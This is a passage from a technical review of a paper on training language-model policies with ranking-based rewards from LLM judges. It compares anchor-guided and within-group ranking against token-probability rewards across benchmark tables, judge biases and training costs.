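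In the paper's tests, 8 to 16 anchors gave most of the benefit, and results levelled off or fell slightly at 256, possibly because the extra anchors were too similar. The choice of anchors may matter as much as the number. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked chatbots using 22 anchors and more than 850,000 comparisons, and found that the choice of anchor affected the ranking's reliability about as much as the choice of judge. It favours mediocre anchors, because an anchor that beats or loses to nearly every model can't distinguish between those models.

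### What the policies gained

Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 prompts, with groups of eight responses. The table shows results with 8-billion-parameter reward models and a policy that reasons before answering. AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 figures are win rates, WildBench figures are scores out of 100, and the last two columns are accuracies.

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
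|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.4 | 6.4 | 46.6 | 55.4 | 38.8 |
| Discriminative model | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 52.7 | 42.0 |
| Token probability | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 51.4 | 41.2 |
| Wins within the group | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 55.1 | 46.4 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 40.0 | 10.4 | 57.8 | 57.3 | 47.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 55.4 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 56.9 | 48.6 |

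Both forms of ranking beat the token probability on all five benchmarks, though some of the gaps are small relative to the sampling error. AlpacaEval2 has 805 prompts, so a win rate near 40% has a standard error of roughly 1.7 points, and the difference between 38.7% and 39.4% means little. The gain from 35.8% to 41.3% is less likely to be noise, especially since the other benchmarks also showed gains. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the policy and 3-billion-parameter reward models, the AlpacaEval2 win rate rose less, from 30.9% to 33.2% with group wins and 34.5% with anchors.

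Repairing cycles added 0.6 points on AlpacaEval2 with the smaller reward model and 1.9 with the larger one. The 1.9-point gain is larger than the 1.3-point gain from voting and repair together, so if the ablation kept the eight votes, voting without repair was no better than a single vote.

The three chat benchmarks use language models as judges. GPT-5 decided the AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 comparisons, each against an answer from GPT-4. GPT-4o had already chosen which checkpoint of each policy to test. These judges and the reward models may share preferences, such as for a certain length or layout. AlpacaEval2's correction for length removes only part of that risk. On ArenaHardV2, the rise from 7.8% to 11.2% is about 17 of the 500 prompts. WildBench uses a model to rate answers one at a time, the kind of judgment ranking is meant to improve on.

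Ranking doesn't remove a judge's biases either. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that biases towards a position or towards wordy answers become a problem when raw judge scores serve as rewards. A judge that slightly but consistently prefers long answers would rank the longest one first, and a strict order would turn that slight preference into a full step of reward. RRC assigns the two positions at random in each comparison, which turns position bias into noise. But the RRC paper also says repeated votes use identical inputs. If so, all eight votes on a pair share the same position bias, and the majority verdict keeps it.

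The last two benchmarks have answer keys, so they avoid these problems. Anchors raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 41.2% to 47.8%, or 33 more correct answers out of 500. On MMLU-Redux, which tests general knowledge, they raised it from 51.4% to 55.4%, but this only matched the policy's accuracy before reinforcement learning, because token-probability rewards had lowered it.

### Ranking or more opponents

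A token-probability reward requires one comparison per response, and RRC requires several, so RRC's advantage could come from the extra computation. To check this, Wang and colleagues gave the token-probability method more queries, using 3-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | WildBench | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, one query | 31.4 | 50.2 | 52.4 | 44.8 |
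| Averaged probabilities | 30.1 | 51.4 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Majority voting | 32.8 | 52.1 | 52.8 | 45.2 |
| Wins within the group | 36.4 | 55.6 | 54.4 | 45.6 |
| Wins against anchors | 35.8 | 56.8 | 55.0 | 46.4 |

The last four rows are supposed to use the same number of queries, but that can't be exactly true because the two ranking methods use different numbers. The results still show that extra queries alone didn't close the gap on the chat benchmarks.

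The most surprising row is the one for averaged probabilities, where the policy did slightly worse on AlpacaEval2 than with a single reading and 4.2 points worse on MMLU-Redux. Averaging over traces should recover a graded score from saturated readings, and it reduces noise without changing the expected score, so it shouldn't do harm. Either training runs vary by several points, in which case many of the paper's smaller differences are unreliable, or the policy needed something other than a finer score against one reference.

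The comparison also changes both the type of score and the opponents. The averaged probabilities all come from judging responses against the same reference response, while RRC's wins come from seven or eight different opponents. A reference much weaker than the group loses to every response, however many times the judge compares them. Different opponents can separate responses that a single reference can't. The ArenaRL results suggest this, since a round robin beat a single anchor by 5.1 points.

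The missing experiment would average the token probabilities over RRC's eight anchors. If the probabilities are always 0.98 or 0.02, the average is a rescaled count of wins, and GRPO would work the same with either. A judge that used several opponents could therefore keep most of RRC's benefit while still using probabilities. Wang and colleagues come close to this view when they write that the problem lies in treating token probabilities as absolute rewards, rather than in using them at all.

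### Removing the reasoning

Wang and colleagues attribute the weakness of token-probability rewards partly to saturation, citing the HelpSteer3 probabilities. If saturation were the main obstacle, a judge that skips the reasoning should train a clearly better policy. The AlpacaEval2 results given earlier don't show a clear improvement, with a gain of 1.0 point for the smaller reward model and a loss of 0.7 for the larger.

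The other results are just as mixed. The paper reports this comparison for three pairings of policy and reward model, with and without reasoning by the policy, on five benchmarks. Removing the judge's reasoning raised 16 of the 30 scores, lowered 13 and left one unchanged, with an average change of zero. For the Qwen policy with reasoning, removing the judge's reasoning lowered all five scores, including MATH-500 from 48.8% to 45.2%.

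This only weakly supports the idea that saturation is the main bottleneck, although a loss of accuracy could have hidden the benefit of less saturation. The paper also doesn't report how close to 0 or 1 these judges' probabilities were, and CAMEL's first-token probabilities were extreme even before any reasoning.

The discriminative model's results are another reason for doubt. Its real-valued scores can represent margins, but its policy had the lowest AlpacaEval2 and ArenaHardV2 win rates in the main table of any policy trained with reinforcement learning. RRC's evenly spaced rewards represent margins poorly, yet its policies did best. In these experiments, ranking the responses correctly seems to have mattered more than spacing their scores correctly.

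### Comparisons and training time

Wang and colleagues present anchors as the more efficient version of RRC, but at the settings they used, anchors need more comparisons. Self-competitive ranking of $m$ responses takes $m(m-1)/2$ comparisons, while anchor-guided ranking with $n$ anchors takes $mn$. With eight responses and eight anchors, self-competitive ranking takes 28 comparisons and anchor-guided ranking takes 64. With eight votes per comparison, the totals are 224 and 512. They describe the number of comparisons in self-competitive ranking as growing like $m \log m$, but their formula grows with the square of $m$.

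Using $n$ anchors reduces the number of comparisons in a group of $m$ only when $n < (m-1)/2$. A group of eight would need three anchors or fewer, and eight anchors help only in groups of at least 18. In groups of 64, the size used for DeepSeekMath, eight anchors would require 512 comparisons instead of 2,016.

The reported training times nevertheless favour anchors:

| Reward | Hours |
|---|---|
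| Discriminative model | 8.2 |
| Token probability | 10.5 |
| Wins within the group | 13.2 |
| Wins within the group, 8 votes | 15.2 |
| Wins against anchors | 10.6 |
| Wins against anchors, 8 votes | 11.8 |

Writing the anchors took about an hour on 16 GPUs. Scheduling is the most likely reason for the shorter time. The judge can compare a response with its anchors as soon as the policy finishes writing it, but a comparison within the group has to wait for both responses, so one slow response delays seven comparisons. *Reasoning Arena* also describes this delay for round robins.

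Eight times as many votes added only 1.2 to 2 hours, so the judge's work must have overlapped heavily with the rest of training. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs. With less hardware for the judge, or a judge that writes longer traces, the 64 comparisons could take longer than the 28.
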